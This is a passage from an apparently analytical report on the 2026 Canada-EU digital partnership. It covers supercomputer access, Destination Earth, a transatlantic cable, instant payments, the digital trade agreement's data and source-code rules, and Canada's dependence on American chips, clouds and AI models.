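| Training a very large commercial model (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | About 350 million | 55 times |

The last row assumes a model similar in scale to the largest of 2025, and newer models probably need more computing. JUPITER would take about 20 months to train it, even if all its chips did nothing else. EuroHPC has to share the machine, so it would never approve such a run. Therefore, neither Canada nor any other member can use its access to compete with the leading American companies at training their largest models.

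Adapting an existing model takes so little computing that a small company could do it many times with a Playground allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours. Universities can also train small models from scratch, test new training methods and study how models work. Training a 70-billion-parameter model is near the upper limit. It would need more than twice the 2 million GPU-hours in the estimate based on applications, so one such project could use up everything Canadian teams might expect to win in a year.

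JUPITER is one of the best machines in the world for scientific simulation. According to EUbusiness, climate researchers can use it to run models with a resolution of about a kilometre, fine enough to improve forecasts of heavy storms and floods. The large AI data centres can't replace it for some of this work, because many simulations need high-precision arithmetic and companies increasingly buy chips designed for the less precise calculations in AI.

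EuroHPC access is least suited to running a finished AI product. A company that answers customers' questions all day needs chips that are always available, but EuroHPC awards a fixed amount of computing time for a limited period. A Canadian start-up could develop its model in Europe but would normally have to rent commercial capacity to sell it. That capacity is scarce in Canada. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, an AI company, told Scott that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

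## The other technology projects in the partnership

According to Mark Scott's *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026), only three of the technology measures from Montreal had moved beyond the proposal stage by 2 November 2026: Canada's EuroHPC membership, the digital trade agreement and the competition agreement. The leaders also promised to cooperate on climate modelling, a transatlantic cable, instant payments and AI, but most of these projects have no known budget or deadline. Canada and Germany have gone further on AI in a separate partnership.

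### Destination Earth

Destination Earth is the European Commission's project to build a "digital twin" of the planet, a set of detailed computer models that scientists update with real observations. McLauchlan reported from Montreal that Canada will contribute to the project. Virkkunen, speaking there, called it "one of Europe's most strategic data assets".

A climate or weather model divides the globe into cells and calculates each cell's wind, temperature and moisture in short time steps. Smaller cells can show storms and valleys that larger ones blur, but halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and also requires time steps half as long, so the computing grows about eightfold. Global climate models have typically used cells about 100 km wide, while Destination Earth's climate twin uses cells of about 5 km. By the same rule, that takes some 8,000 times as much computing,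 which is why the twins run on EuroHPC machines such as LUMI and MareNostrum 5.

The climate twin projects conditions decades ahead. A second twin forecasts extreme weather over the next few days and can model a single region in more detail. A Canadian city planning its flood defences could use the first to see how often heavy rain might overwhelm them in 2050, and the second to prepare for a particular storm.

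It is unclear what Canada will contribute to Destination Earth. Observations of Arctic sea ice, snow and wildfires would be an obvious choice. The European Space Agency, which runs the project's user platform, has had a cooperation agreement with Canada since 1979, and this may make the practical arrangements easier. Funding is more of a problem because the EU pays for the project through the Digital Europe Programme, with which Canada is not associated. Canadian institutions would probably have to fund their own participation.

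The Commission and the Canadian government still have to agree on what Canada supplies and what access it gets in return. The Commission aims to complete the digital replica by 2030, but Canada's part has no known date. The project will have delivered something for Canada once Canadian data feeds into the twins or a Canadian forecaster can order a detailed run for a Canadian region.

### The transatlantic data cable

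Canada and the EU said they would take the first steps towards a cable to "give Canada and Europe a direct, secure route for rapid data exchange". The first step is apparently a study. Shortly before the summit, Stan (2026) reported in *Norway's Bulk reportedly seeks Canadian owner for cable bypassing US* that the two sides planned to back a study of new subsea links between Europe, Canada and Asia. They had already agreed to explore new routes, including in the Arctic, at their digital partnership meeting in December 2025, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership*.

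Roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, according to an estimate by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that McLauchlan cites. The estimate appears to date from 2018, so the present figure may differ. A cable to Europe would probably not change the figure much, because it would not affect Canadians' use of many American services or the routing of some domestic traffic through American hubs, where networks exchange data. A better measure of the cable's success would be the share of traffic between Canada and Europe that avoids the United States.

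The most developed candidate is the Leif Erikson cable system, a project of the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure. Stan describes a route from the southern tip of Norway across 4,600 km of the Atlantic to Happy Valley-Goose Bay in Labrador, then about 1,900 km underground through Quebec to Montreal. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip over the 6,500 km would take about 65 milliseconds. The round trip between Canada and central Europe already takes only about 100 milliseconds, and data for Germany would still have to travel on from Norway. The cable would therefore be more useful as a secure or spare route than as a faster one.

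The cable would cost more than $620 million to build. Suppliers have signed on, but Bulk still needs customers, funding, permits for the land route and the support of Indigenous communities along it. The company also wants a Canadian partner to own most of the cable. "It needs to be a Canadian sovereign cable system," its founder, Peder Nærbø, told Bloomberg. Only a few cables connect Canada directly to countries other than the United States, and no Canadian company owns any of them.

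Bulk is already 65% Canadian-owned, through two funds of a subsidiary of the insurer Sun Life. Nærbø said that Canada's Major Projects Office, government investment bodies and some of the largest telecoms companies had been in touch, which is still far from a commitment. When Bloomberg asked the telecoms companies about the project, Rogers and Telus did not respond and BCE, which owns Bell, declined to comment.

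The EU has committed $119 million to a different cable, the Pan-Arctic cable between Europe and Greenland, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *EU backs new Arctic subsea cable linking Greenland directly to Europe*. It did so partly because the Red Sea cables, which carry most of Europe's data traffic with Asia, are at risk. The new cable could later continue to Canada, and from there to Japan and South Korea, according to WinFuture's *Unterseekabel soll Europa, Grönland & Kanada verbinden* (2026). Euronews' *EU seeks secure Arctic link to Asia via Greenland and Canada* (2026) presents that longer route as the EU's aim. The $119 million does not pay for a Canadian section, and would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the Leif Erikson cable.

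Canada and the EU must now commission the study and decide whether to support a particular route. The best early sign that a project will go ahead would be a government or telecoms company buying a large amount of capacity in advance, because lenders want to see customers before construction starts. A signed and funded construction contract would be stronger evidence.

### Instant payments

The Prime Minister of Canada lists the payment link among the measures the two sides will negotiate "over the coming months". The link would let Canadians send money to people and businesses in the EU almost immediately. At present, a bank transfer across the Atlantic can take a day or more, and it often passes through several banks, each of which may charge a fee.

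Suppose a woman in Halifax sends C$160 to a friend in Lyon, at an exchange rate of C$1.60 to the euro. Her bank would pay the C$160 through the Canadian system to a currency dealer with accounts on both sides. The dealer would then pay €100, less any fee, through the European system to the friend's bank. The banks would have only seconds to check for fraud and sanctions. The dealer would also need euros ready at night and on weekends, when currency markets are closed.

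Europe's side of the link is largely in place. Since October 2025, EU law has required euro-area banks to offer instant euro payments, which must arrive within ten seconds at any hour.

Canada's equivalent, the Real-Time Rail, had still not launched on 30 October 2026 after years of delay, according to McLauchlan, with a first phase expected in the fall. Canadians can already send each other money within minutes by Interac e-Transfer. On the new system, banks would also settle each payment with each other immediately, and the payment would be final. BetaKit has reported, citing unnamed sources, that the first rollout will probably not include the big banks. Most Canadians bank with them, so a link to Europe would reach few people until they join.

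The governments that made this promise do not run the payment systems. Payments Canada, which Parliament created, is building the Real-Time Rail. In Europe, the European Central Bank runs one instant payment system and a bank-owned company runs another, so the Commission can only encourage a connection. Payments Canada has to act first, by launching its system and bringing in the large banks. The European Central Bank has been preparing a similar link with India, which could give the negotiators a model.

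The payment link has no known budget or launch date. It could reasonably count as delivered when a customer of a large Canadian bank can send money to an ordinary European account in under a minute and see the full cost beforehand.

### Cloud, data and AI models

In paragraph 16 of the joint statement, the leaders promise to work together on digital infrastructure, covering most of what a company needs to build an AI product, from cloud capacity to models. The European Council's text gives "unprecedented demand" as the reason. Canada and the EU will also strengthen cooperation on advanced computing and AI infrastructure, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026). Mark Scott writes that the main aim is to give start-ups, smaller businesses and researchers more access.

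"Joint work" could mean anything from a shared data centre to an annual meeting of officials. One useful and fairly cheap project would be a common definition of a "sovereign" cloud service. A provider that met the definition in Canada or the EU could then bid for public contracts in the other without a second set of checks. Agreeing on a definition would not be easy, because EU governments have argued for years about how free of foreign control a cloud provider must be.

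The next step is probably up to the Digital Partnership Council. EUbusiness reported that at the council's first meeting, in December 2025, the two sides reaffirmed their commitment to secure and sovereign cloud infrastructure and data centres. The Montreal text repeats some of this. A named project with a budget and an organisation in charge would be real progress.

Companies will have to do much of this work, especially in cloud computing, because they own most of the data centres and choose where to build them. Martha Hall Findlay, who directs the University of Calgary's School of Public Policy, told Smith before the summit that governments can make rules and treaties, but "businesses actually have to do the work, sign the contracts".

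### AI safety, standards and a possible regulator

Mark Scott reports that Canada and the EU committed to work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments, digital identities and cybersecurity arrangements. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's checks. For example, a Toronto developer could have its model tested in Canada and use the results to satisfy a European authority.

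The two sides first need comparable assessments. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of powerful models, while Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The leaders said they would bring their standards closer "through CETA", which already lets each side accept some of the other's product tests. That approach works well for machinery and electrical goods, whose tests are settled. Methods for testing AI models change almost as fast as the models, so officials could spend two years agreeing on a test that is out of date when they finish. A published list of the assessments that both sides accept would be a first sign of progress.

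Digital identity may move faster. In a December 2025 memorandum, Canada and the EU planned to share knowledge, test technologies and align their standards, with mutual recognition as a later goal, according to the Government of Canada. A Canadian graduate might eventually use a credential on a phone to prove a degree to a European employer. The first practical result will come when a European service accepts a Canadian credential outside a trial.

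McLauchlan also reported that officials were considering an AI regulatory body. There is no known public proposal for its powers, budget or legal form. A joint regulator seems unlikely, because the EU already has its own AI Office and both sides would have to give up some authority. A Canadian regulator that works closely with the AI Office would be simpler. If it had powers to fine companies or block products, Canada's Parliament would almost certainly have to pass a law, so a bill would be the first firm sign of such a regulator.

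Little seems to have followed so far. Four days after the summit, Solomon met Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, in Berlin. They stressed international work on AI safety and common AI standards, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). The department's account of the talks does not mention a regulator.

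### Quantum technology, semiconductors and satellites

Canada and the EU's most detailed known plans for quantum technology date from December 2025, before Montreal. The two sides said then that they would explore more joint research on quantum computing, communication and sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very precise measurements. The Government of Canada's text of that statement also includes exchanges of researchers, engineers and students. The work would build on existing Horizon Europe projects, so its future depends partly on whether Canada joins the next Horizon programme. New, funded joint calls for proposals would show that the two sides had moved beyond exploring.

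In December 2025, Canada and the EU reaffirmed that they wanted resilient semiconductor supply chains. Canada has since signed a joint declaration with Germany alone, which the Government of Canada announced in *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026). It is a declaration of intent and does not require either country to buy or build anything. An investment in a chip or packaging plant, or a long-term supply contract, would be better evidence of cooperation.

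Canada should also get better access to Europe's satellite navigation and communications systems, according to Mark Scott. Anyone with a modern phone can already use the ordinary signal of Galileo, the EU's navigation system, so better navigation access presumably means access to its encrypted service for governments. Canada is also buying its own satellite communications. Stan reported that Canada's Defence Investment Agency gave the Canadian operator Telesat a C$2.3 billion contract in August 2026 for military links in the Arctic.

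### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Canada's investment in Cohere is far larger than the known funding for any of the joint projects. BetaKit reported that the federal government would invest up to $1.6 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars, which is nearly twice the budget for Canada's planned public supercomputer. "Up to" usually means that part of the money depends on conditions, so the final sum could be much smaller.

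Cohere develops language models mainly for businesses and governments, including customers that want to run them on their own computers. Aleph Alpha has pursued a similar market in Germany. McLauchlan describes their deal as a partnership in which Cohere is effectively acquiring Aleph Alpha, while Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls it a merger. The difference matters to Germany, which has also announced support for Cohere's growth, because an acquisition would normally move control to Toronto.

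Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to strengthen AI capacity and reduce technological dependence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The EU as a whole is not a party to this alliance, which is easy to confuse with the Alliance for the Future.

The two countries have also moved fairly quickly on LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop AI systems that are safe by design. Their February declaration named LawZero's work only as a possible area for cooperation. By early November, both had announced that they would invest in it. Two governments can agree on a grant or a share purchase much more easily than Canada and 27 EU countries can on a common programme.

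In Berlin, Solomon also met ministers from France and the Netherlands, and representatives of SAP, the German software company that invested in both Cohere and Aleph Alpha in 2023. More governments and companies may join, so the partnership could grow, but Canada and Germany have yet to pay the money they announced. For Cohere, the details to look for are the number and price of the shares Canada receives, and whether the company must keep its headquarters or research in Canada.

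### Commitments by status

The table gives the position in early November 2026, with the most advanced commitments first.

| Commitment | Status | Who must act next | Known money or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's stake in Cohere (outside the Alliance) | Investment announced | Canadian government and Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion |
| Support for LawZero (outside the Alliance) | Investment announced | Canada and Germany | None known |
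| Instant payment link | Negotiations promised | Payments Canada, then the European operators | First phase of the Real-Time Rail expected in fall 2026; no date for the link |
| Transatlantic cable | Study planned | Canada and the EU | None known; the leading candidate would cost over $620 million |
| Destination Earth | Canadian contribution announced, terms unclear | European Commission and Canada | EU target of 2030; no date for Canada |
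| Digital identity and credentials | Memorandum signed in 2025; recognition still a goal | Officials on both sides | None known |
| Semiconductors | Statements of intent, including one with Germany alone | Governments and chip companies | None known |
| Quantum research | Both sides exploring | Research funders on both sides | Depends partly on the next Horizon programme, from 2028 |
| Cloud, data, models and software | General promise of joint work | Probably the Digital Partnership Council | None known |
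| Recognition of AI safety assessments | General aim | Officials on both sides | None known |
| Satellite navigation and communications | Better access promised | Canada and the EU | None known |
| AI regulatory body | Under consideration | Canadian government, if the body is Canadian | None known |

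## What the digital trade agreement changes for companies

Companies cannot yet read the Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement. Negotiators finished it on 30 October 2026, and lawyers are now checking the wording. Geist (2026) wrote in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* that the text was unlikely to come out for months.

For now, the official summaries are the only direct evidence of what the agreement contains. The fullest is the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), which lists a framework for data flows, rules on electronic contracts, signatures and invoices, and protection against spam and deceptive sellers. *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*, a page from Canada's foreign and trade ministry, Global Affairs Canada, also lists areas where Canada keeps its ability to regulate, including privacy, culture, cybersecurity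 and financial regulation.

The best guides to the details are the EU's two earlier digital trade agreements. The one with Singapore took effect on 1 February 2026, and the EU signed the one with South Korea in June. Geist expects the Canadian agreement to follow them, but they differ in places, so the Canadian text may not match any given detail in them.

The forecast is more reliable for some rules than for others. By July, negotiators had made substantial progress on data flows, privacy and electronic contracts (MLex, *EU, Canada make progress on cross-border data flows, privacy*, 2026). In August they had still not settled the agreement's scope, the protection of source code or a Canadian request for specific rules on financial data (Kroet, *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*, 2026). Those are the three subjects on which the Canadian text is most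 likely to differ from the earlier agreements.

Canada and the EU traded €19.8 billion in digitally delivered services, such as software subscriptions and online consulting, in 2025, according to the European Commission. Canada sold €8.6 billion of that to the EU and bought €11.2 billion. Companies already do this business without a digital agreement, so they will probably gain more in legal certainty than in new customers.

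The agreement is also unlikely to open any new service sector. Under the EU's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, the right to sell a service still depends on their older free trade agreement. Canada's equivalent of that older agreement is CETA. If CETA does not let a Canadian firm offer a regulated financial service in Germany today, the digital agreement probably won't change that.

### How much is new

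CETA has only a short chapter on electronic commerce. Canada has accepted much more detailed rules in CUSMA, its agreement with the United States and Mexico, and in the CPTPP, a mainly Pacific trade agreement. Its updated agreement with Ukraine also covers data flows, data localisation and source code, according to a Canadian official's testimony on openparliament.ca. Most of the digital trade agreement's rules would therefore be new between Canada and the EU but familiar to the Canadian government.

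| Subject | CETA | CUSMA and CPTPP | EU agreements with Singapore and South Korea (guide only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Electronic contracts and signatures | Dialogue on signatures | Governments may not reject a signature just because it is electronic | Similar, and also covers contracts |
| Cross-border data | Rule for financial firms only | General right to transfer data, limits on localisation | List of banned restrictions, with exceptions |
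| Source code | No rule | Protected; the CPTPP covers only mass-market software | Protected, with broad exceptions for regulators |
| Consumer protection | Dialogue | Laws against fraud and deception | The same, plus information and redress |
| Spam | Dialogue | Opt-out, consent or another limit | Opt-out and consent |

The ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as a border charge on a software download, changes almost nothing. Article 16.3 of CETA, which Global Affairs Canada publishes, already prohibits these duties but allows both sides to charge internal taxes. A Canadian company that sells downloads in Europe therefore pays no duty on them now, but may have to collect value added tax (VAT).

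The Singapore agreement forbids governments to treat a contract as invalid solely because it was made electronically, unless their own law provides otherwise. Under the South Korean agreement, governments only "endeavour" to ensure this. European and Canadian law already accept most electronic contracts, so the Canada-EU agreement would mainly prevent either side from withdrawing that acceptance.

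Electronic signatures are more complicated, because EU law treats them as equal to handwritten ones only if they are "qualified", meaning issued under strict identity checks. Both earlier agreements let governments require certified signatures for some kinds of transaction, so a Canadian firm could still need a European certificate for some contracts. The two sides would also encourage compatible systems for electronic invoices, which may save more paperwork.

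The consumer rules require governments to outlaw deceptive selling and give buyers a way to obtain redress. Canada and the EU already have such laws, so a company that complies with them should have little to change.

The rules on spam could cause Canada more difficulty. Both earlier agreements require governments to let companies email existing customers about similar products without asking for consent again. Canada's anti-spam law allows this for only two years after a purchase. A footnote in the South Korean agreement permits such a time limit, but the Singapore agreement has no equivalent. Canada may have to relax its law if its own agreement lacks the footnote, so Canadian negotiators presumably asked for one.

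### Data flows and localisation

A data localisation rule makes a company store or process data in a particular country, which can force a small firm to rent servers in every market it enters. The Singapore and South Korean agreements ban several kinds of localisation rule. A government may not require local servers, forbid storage in the other party's territory, or let data leave only if the company also keeps a copy in the country. Under the South Korean agreement, a government also may not require companies to get its approval before each transfer.

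A government can still restrict data for a "legitimate public policy objective", as long as the restriction is not a disguised barrier to trade and goes no further than the objective requires. If a Member State ordered all accounting software to keep its records on local servers so that tax inspectors could see them, Canada would have a good case for arguing that a duty to hand over the records on request would work just as well.

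CUSMA's ban on localisation is stricter because it has no such exception of its own. The EU's approach therefore leaves governments more freedom than Canada has under CUSMA.

Both EU agreements exclude data held by a government or by a company on its behalf. A Canadian province could still require a contractor to keep public health records in Canada, and a French ministry could require servers in France. This exclusion may matter more than the general rule to companies that sell cloud services to governments.

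### Privacy law stays as it is

The data flow rules do not override the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The European Commission's *Directives for the Negotiation of a Digital Trade Agreement with Canada* (2025) required negotiators to address unjustified data localisation while "neither negotiating nor affecting" the EU's personal data protection rules.

A separate article on privacy achieves this in the two earlier agreements. Either side may restrict transfers of personal data as long as its law provides some generally available way to make them. The government does not have to show that the restriction is necessary, although it would for other data. The GDPR easily meets the condition because it allows transfers under approved contract clauses or an adequacy finding.

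Most Canadian companies will continue to receive personal data from European customers under the Commission's existing adequacy finding. EU judges have twice struck down similar arrangements with the United States. If Canada lost its finding, the digital agreement would not restore it, and Canadian companies would have to rely on contract clauses instead.

Canada should also be able to keep its own approach to cross-border data. Its federal privacy law makes a company responsible for personal data it sends abroad for processing but does not generally restrict where the data can go. In its *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), the American technology think tank ITIF urged Canada to keep this framework.

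Much business data contains personal details such as names, so the privacy article will apply to it. The new rules will be most useful for data that is not about people, such as readings from factory machines.

### Source code and the inspection of AI systems

Software companies fear that a government will demand their source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to a local competitor. Both earlier EU agreements ban such demands. Critics of the ban worry that an AI developer could use it to keep regulators from examining a harmful system.

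Article 11 of the European Commission's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), the South Korean text as the Commission proposed it for signature, largely addresses that concern. It lets regulators, police, courts and official testing bodies require access to source code before or after a product goes on sale, provided they are investigating, inspecting or enforcing a law with a legitimate public purpose and protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. The named purposes include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Competition authorities may also order access to code to keep digital markets open. The Singapore agreement has nearly identical provisions.

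A German authority might suspect a Canadian hiring program of discriminating against women. The EU's AI Act lets the authority demand the source code of a high-risk system if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The agreement's exception covers such a request, so the Canadian developer could insist on confidentiality but could not withhold the code.

The exception covers only public authorities and bodies to which they have delegated powers, so a law that gave journalists or independent researchers a right to inspect code would be harder to defend. The exception is also useful only if an authority has a law to enforce. The EU has the AI Act, but Canada has no general AI law, so a Canadian regulator would have to rely on privacy, competition or human rights law. The lack of an AI law is a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI systems in Canada than a source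 code rule of this kind would be.

The ban may not cover an AI model's trained parameters, which mainly determine its behaviour but are not source code in the ordinary sense. Neither EU agreement defines source code, so a regulator that asks to test a model or examine its parameters could reasonably argue that the ban does not apply. CUSMA protects companies more, because it also covers algorithms expressed in the code and allows regulators access only for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding.

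All this assumes that Canada and the EU kept the usual wording. When they launched the talks, the Commission aimed to prohibit forced transfers of source code, according to its announcement as republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York. The Commission's October summary of the result does not mention source code, so the negotiators may have kept, changed or dropped the standard article.

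Outside experts had given somewhat different advice. Leblond and Camilleri (2025) recommended avoiding forced disclosure "except for legitimate public interest purposes", which is close to the EU's position. ITIF focused on preventing back doors in the protection. The EU's exceptions are broad, but companies would still have the safeguards against leaks, and narrower exceptions would make AI harder to supervise.

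### Freedom to regulate AI

The EU should still be able to enforce and amend the AI Act. Its negotiating directives required every commitment to fit existing EU law and allow the EU to develop its digital policies. The South Korean agreement confirms, in a footnote on data transfers, that governments may require AI products to pass an assessment before sale.

Canada needs the same freedom for laws it has not yet written. *Code Before Clause*, a Canadian policy paper, argued that Canada should negotiate only if it could keep setting its own rules on data, algorithms and cloud services. The areas that Global Affairs Canada lists do not include AI, but they are only examples.

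Both earlier agreements have an article headed "Right to Regulate", but it offers less protection than its title suggests because it only reaffirms a right the parties already have. The specific exceptions provide most of the protection. When the Canadian text appears, the first thing to check is whether it still lists trustworthy AI among the public policy objectives. If it does, a future Canadian AI law should be safe from challenge under the agreement as long as it treats European and Canadian companies alike and restricts data no more than necessary.

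### From conclusion to entry into force

The talks formally began in Toronto on 5 March 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Driving shared prosperity* (2026). They took less than eight months, but approval will almost certainly take longer.

On the EU side, after the legal check and translation, the Commission proposes that the Council, where the Member States' ministers meet, authorise signature. After signature, the European Parliament must consent before the Council formally concludes the agreement, as EEAS's *EU and the Republic of Korea sign landmark Digital Trade Agreement* explains for South Korea.

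National parliaments probably won't have to ratify the digital trade agreement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2465* (2025) authorised signature of the South Korean agreement under the EU's own powers over trade. CETA does need their approval, and in June ten Member States had still not ratified it, according to Kroet's *EU-Canada digital trade agreement could be finalized in autumn, official says* (2026).

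In Canada, the government's policy is to place a signed treaty before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days. Parliament must also pass a bill if Canadian law has to change. The agreement may require few changes, because Canada already follows similar rules under its other agreements. The cabinet then authorises ratification.

| Stage | Singapore | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
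| Negotiations concluded | July 2024 | March 2025 | 30 October 2026 |
| Signature | May 2025 | June 2026 | No known date |
| Entry into force | 1 February 2026 | No known date | No known date |

If the Canadian agreement moves at the pace of Singapore's, it would enter into force around May 2028. The two sides would not sign it until early 2028 if it takes as long as South Korea's. Political pressure could speed this up, but it would be risky for companies to base their 2027 plans on the new rules.

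In the last step, both sides exchange notes confirming that they have finished their procedures. The Singapore agreement took effect on the first day of the second month after that exchange. If the Canadian agreement has the same clause, an exchange in March would bring it into force on 1 May.

### A Canadian AI company with customers in three countries

A hypothetical Toronto company with 40 employees sells an online service for screening job applications. Its customers are employers in Germany, France and Ireland, and it processes the applications on servers in Ontario. The table is based on the assumption that the Canadian agreement follows the EU's earlier ones.

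| Obligation or risk | Now | After entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Signing customers online | Generally valid under national law | Also protected by treaty |
| Customs duty on the service | None | None |
| A new national rule requiring local servers for non-personal data | CETA offers little protection | Canada could challenge it |
| A demand for source code as a condition of sale | CETA offers little protection | Banned, except for regulators and similar cases |
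| GDPR | Applies | Unchanged |
| AI Act | Applies in stages | Unchanged |
| VAT and employment law | Apply | Unchanged |

The AI Act will probably cost this company the most. AI systems that screen job applicants count as high-risk, so the company must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and appoint a representative in the EU. It can normally assess its own compliance without an outside testing body. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so the company should check the current dates. Canadian test results will not satisfy these requirements unless Canada and the EU agree to recognise each other's assessments.

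Under the GDPR, the company needs a data processing contract with each employer. The adequacy finding lets it receive the applications in Ontario. The GDPR also gives applicants rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, so an employer that rejects people automatically may break the law wherever the servers are.

Some rules will still differ between the three countries. Germany generally requires consent for marketing emails, even those sent to other businesses, while France lets a company email business contacts as long as they can opt out. A German employer that pays €20,000 a year for the service normally reports the 19% VAT itself. If the company also sold to individual job seekers, the company would have to collect VAT at each country's rate.

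The Prime Minister of Canada says the agreement will make it easier for Canadian businesses to sell online across Europe. For this company, the agreement mainly helps with problems that have not yet arisen. If Germany introduced a rule requiring local servers, the company would have some protection against having to pay for a second set of machines.

The Toronto company probably could not enforce that protection itself. The Singapore agreement creates rights only between governments, so a company cannot rely on it in court. The company would have to persuade Ottawa to raise the matter with the EU and, if talks failed, to start a formal dispute. In the meantime it would have to comply with the German rule or stop selling in Germany.

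## Whether the partnership lessens dependence on American technology

Canada and the EU present their partnership as a way to reduce their dependence on American technology, but so far it has helped only slightly. Canadian researchers can use more machines that no American company controls, though nearly all of those machines need American chips. A Toronto company that sells software in Germany under the new trade rules will probably also run it on American chips, often in an American company's cloud.

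### The claim and the reactions

In announcing the Alliance, Canada's Prime Minister described sovereignty as "the ability to live our lives as we choose" and wrote that it now requires "secure access" to semiconductors, AI, minerals, energy and payment systems. This is a modest standard, because a country can have secure access to a product without making it, as long as nobody can easily cut off the supply.

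Some of the press went further. In the headline of *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026), TechSpot described an alliance "that doesn't depend on Washington", and in the headline of *Kanada geht auf Abstand zu den USA* (2026), WinFuture reported that Canada was distancing itself from the United States. But TechSpot also quoted Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who expects little practical effect on American dominance. While the United States builds gigawatt-scale data centres, Leicht said, "no amount of cooperation that doesn't result in massive buildouts will help". Mark Scott estimates that the necessary investment could be tens of billions of dollars.

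The White House has shown little public interest in the supercomputers. When Newsweek asked about the summit, officials pointed to Trump's earlier threats over associate membership (Mollman, 2026, *Carney sets June target for Canada-EU partnership after Trump threats*). Washington wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Osman and Hemmadi) and pursues it partly by pushing other countries to adopt American models and hardware. EuroHPC's large orders for American chips fit that aim.

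### Chips, machines, clouds and models

| Layer | Main suppliers | Whose law reaches them | What the partnership changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) design them; TSMC (Taiwan) makes most of them | American and Taiwanese | Almost nothing yet |
| Supercomputers | Eviden (France), HPE (US) | EU law where they stand; American law for the chips and for HPE | Canadians can use more machines under European control |
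| Data centres | Bell, Telus and American companies in Canada | The law of the location and of the owner's country | Joint work promised |
| Networks | Nvidia and HPE inside machines; French, American and Japanese makers of subsea cables | The countries where a cable lands, and those of its owners | A study of new cables |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (all US) | American law, wherever the servers are | Joint work promised |
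| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US); Cohere (Canada) and Mistral (France) are smaller | Mostly American | More computing for research |

Europe's one great strength in chips is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. The US government has some influence even here, because those machines contain American parts. The statements Canada has signed on semiconductors do not add a supplier of AI chips.

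The clearest gain is in supercomputers. If every American cloud company stopped serving Canadian customers, a Canadian group with an allocation on JUPITER could keep working. EuroHPC owns the machine, a German centre runs it, and the French company Eviden built it with the German company ParTec. France agreed in 2025 to buy Eviden's supercomputer business from its parent company, Atos, partly to prevent foreign ownership.

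Data centres are often controlled by companies from another country. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single site in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), compared with the C$2 billion in Ottawa's original computing strategy. Meta must obey Canadian law at that site, but as an American company it must also obey orders from Washington. Another American company, CoreWeave, operates the Canadian data centre for which Cohere received federal money.

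David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres. According to the article, Canada can better protect its own computing from foreign restrictions, but that computing will be smaller and probably more expensive, and the money spent on it will not be available to help businesses adopt AI.

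American law reaches furthest in cloud services. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can obtain data that a provider controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt or Montreal. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would not be given to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025.

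Sanctions are another risk. In the European Council's text of the joint statement, Canada and the EU "deeply regret" American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later chose German software to replace Microsoft's office programs, which suggests that Microsoft's statement did not reassure it.

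A Canadian or European cloud would avoid most of these problems, but Canada and the EU would still have to trust each other's courts. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld a police order for data that the French provider OVHcloud held on servers outside Canada, including in France, although the company argued that French law forbade it to comply. Canada and the EU could usefully settle such conflicts as part of their promised work on "sovereign" clouds.

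Networks may be the easiest layer to change. A direct cable between Canada and Europe would need no American landing permit, and a French manufacturer, Alcatel Submarine Networks, could build it. But the cable would do little to reduce dependence for Canadians who used it to reach an American company's cloud servers in Ireland. JUPITER's internal network also comes from Nvidia, which adds to the dependence on that company.

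### The withdrawal of American AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calls the episode the "Mythos kill-switch" moment, after one of the models. It cites the episode and the trade war as reasons Canada now has to manage its dependence on both Washington and the large technology companies.

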